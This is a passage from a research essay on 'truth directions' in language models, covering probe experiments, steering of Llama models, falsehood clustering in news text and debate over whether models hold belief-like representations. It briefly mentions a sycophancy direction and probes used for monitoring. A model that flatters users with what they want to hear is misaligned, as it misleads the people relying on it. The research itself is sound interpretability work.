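A truth direction emerged even when 99% of the examples were true. The model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 training batches, and true and false examples became linearly separable after about 7,500. The researchers trace this separation to a comparison between the answer the model has memorised and the answer in its input. When the two match, parts of the activation cancel out, leaving a shorter vector than when they differ. The model then rescales the vector to a standard length, which turns the difference in length into one that a linear probe can detect.

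Llama-3-8B, a full-sized model, behaved as the idea predicts. It assigned a correct answer less than a quarter as much probability after two false sentences as after two true ones. Moving its activations along the truth direction tended to raise the probability again.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked about 2.1% of events as certainly false. If one event in an article was marked false, the chance that another event in the same article was too rose to about 4.3%. But annotators give such labels to events that a text presents as not having happened, such as a strike that was called off, so an article that accurately reports two cancelled strikes would count as a cluster of falsehoods.

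If this account is right, it gives a reason to expect partial uniformity. A common truth signal is useful to a model only if the truth of one kind of claim helps to predict the truth of another. False claims about history and medicine may often appear in the same texts, while an arithmetic error may be a poor guide to whether the surrounding facts are true. Domains whose false claims tend to appear together should then share a direction, and others could have their own. Ravfogel and colleagues didn't test this. In their natural-language experiments, they trained each model on one relation at a time, such as where people work, and left generalisation between relations to future work. In the artificial data, "true" also means only the most frequent answer, so a direction that forms this way might mark a popular misconception as true.

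### A general direction may not guide the output

Herrmann and Levinstein want a single representation to meet all four of their requirements, including uniformity and use. Ying and colleagues' steering experiment suggests that one representation may not meet both of these. They added truth directions to Llama-3.1-8B's activations and measured the difference in log probability between the right answer and a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. This difference shifted toward the right answer by 0.05 on average with the domain-specific directions and away from it by 0.07 with the general one.

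These results suggest that the general direction could be useful for monitoring a model but not for changing its behaviour. If the probe has only added specific directions together, the model itself may never use their sum. The comparison is uneven, though, because the questions test only factual knowledge, while the general direction also reflects sycophancy, and the sycophancy direction on its own did even more harm. The effects are also small, so they are only an early sign of a conflict between the two requirements.

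Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many philosophical accounts of belief don't require an internal representation. They looked inside the model partly because they considered behavioural evidence about language models too limited. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses behavioural evidence to test whether attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict what it will do. The tests involve screening for kidney disease, playing the bluffing game Werewolf and forecasting the results of social science experiments. The paper concludes that "belief" is a useful abstraction for highly capable models, at least in such settings.

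A model could meet this behavioural standard while storing truth differently for every domain. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but not a single belief-like representation. A researcher would need to train a separate probe on labelled examples for each domain.
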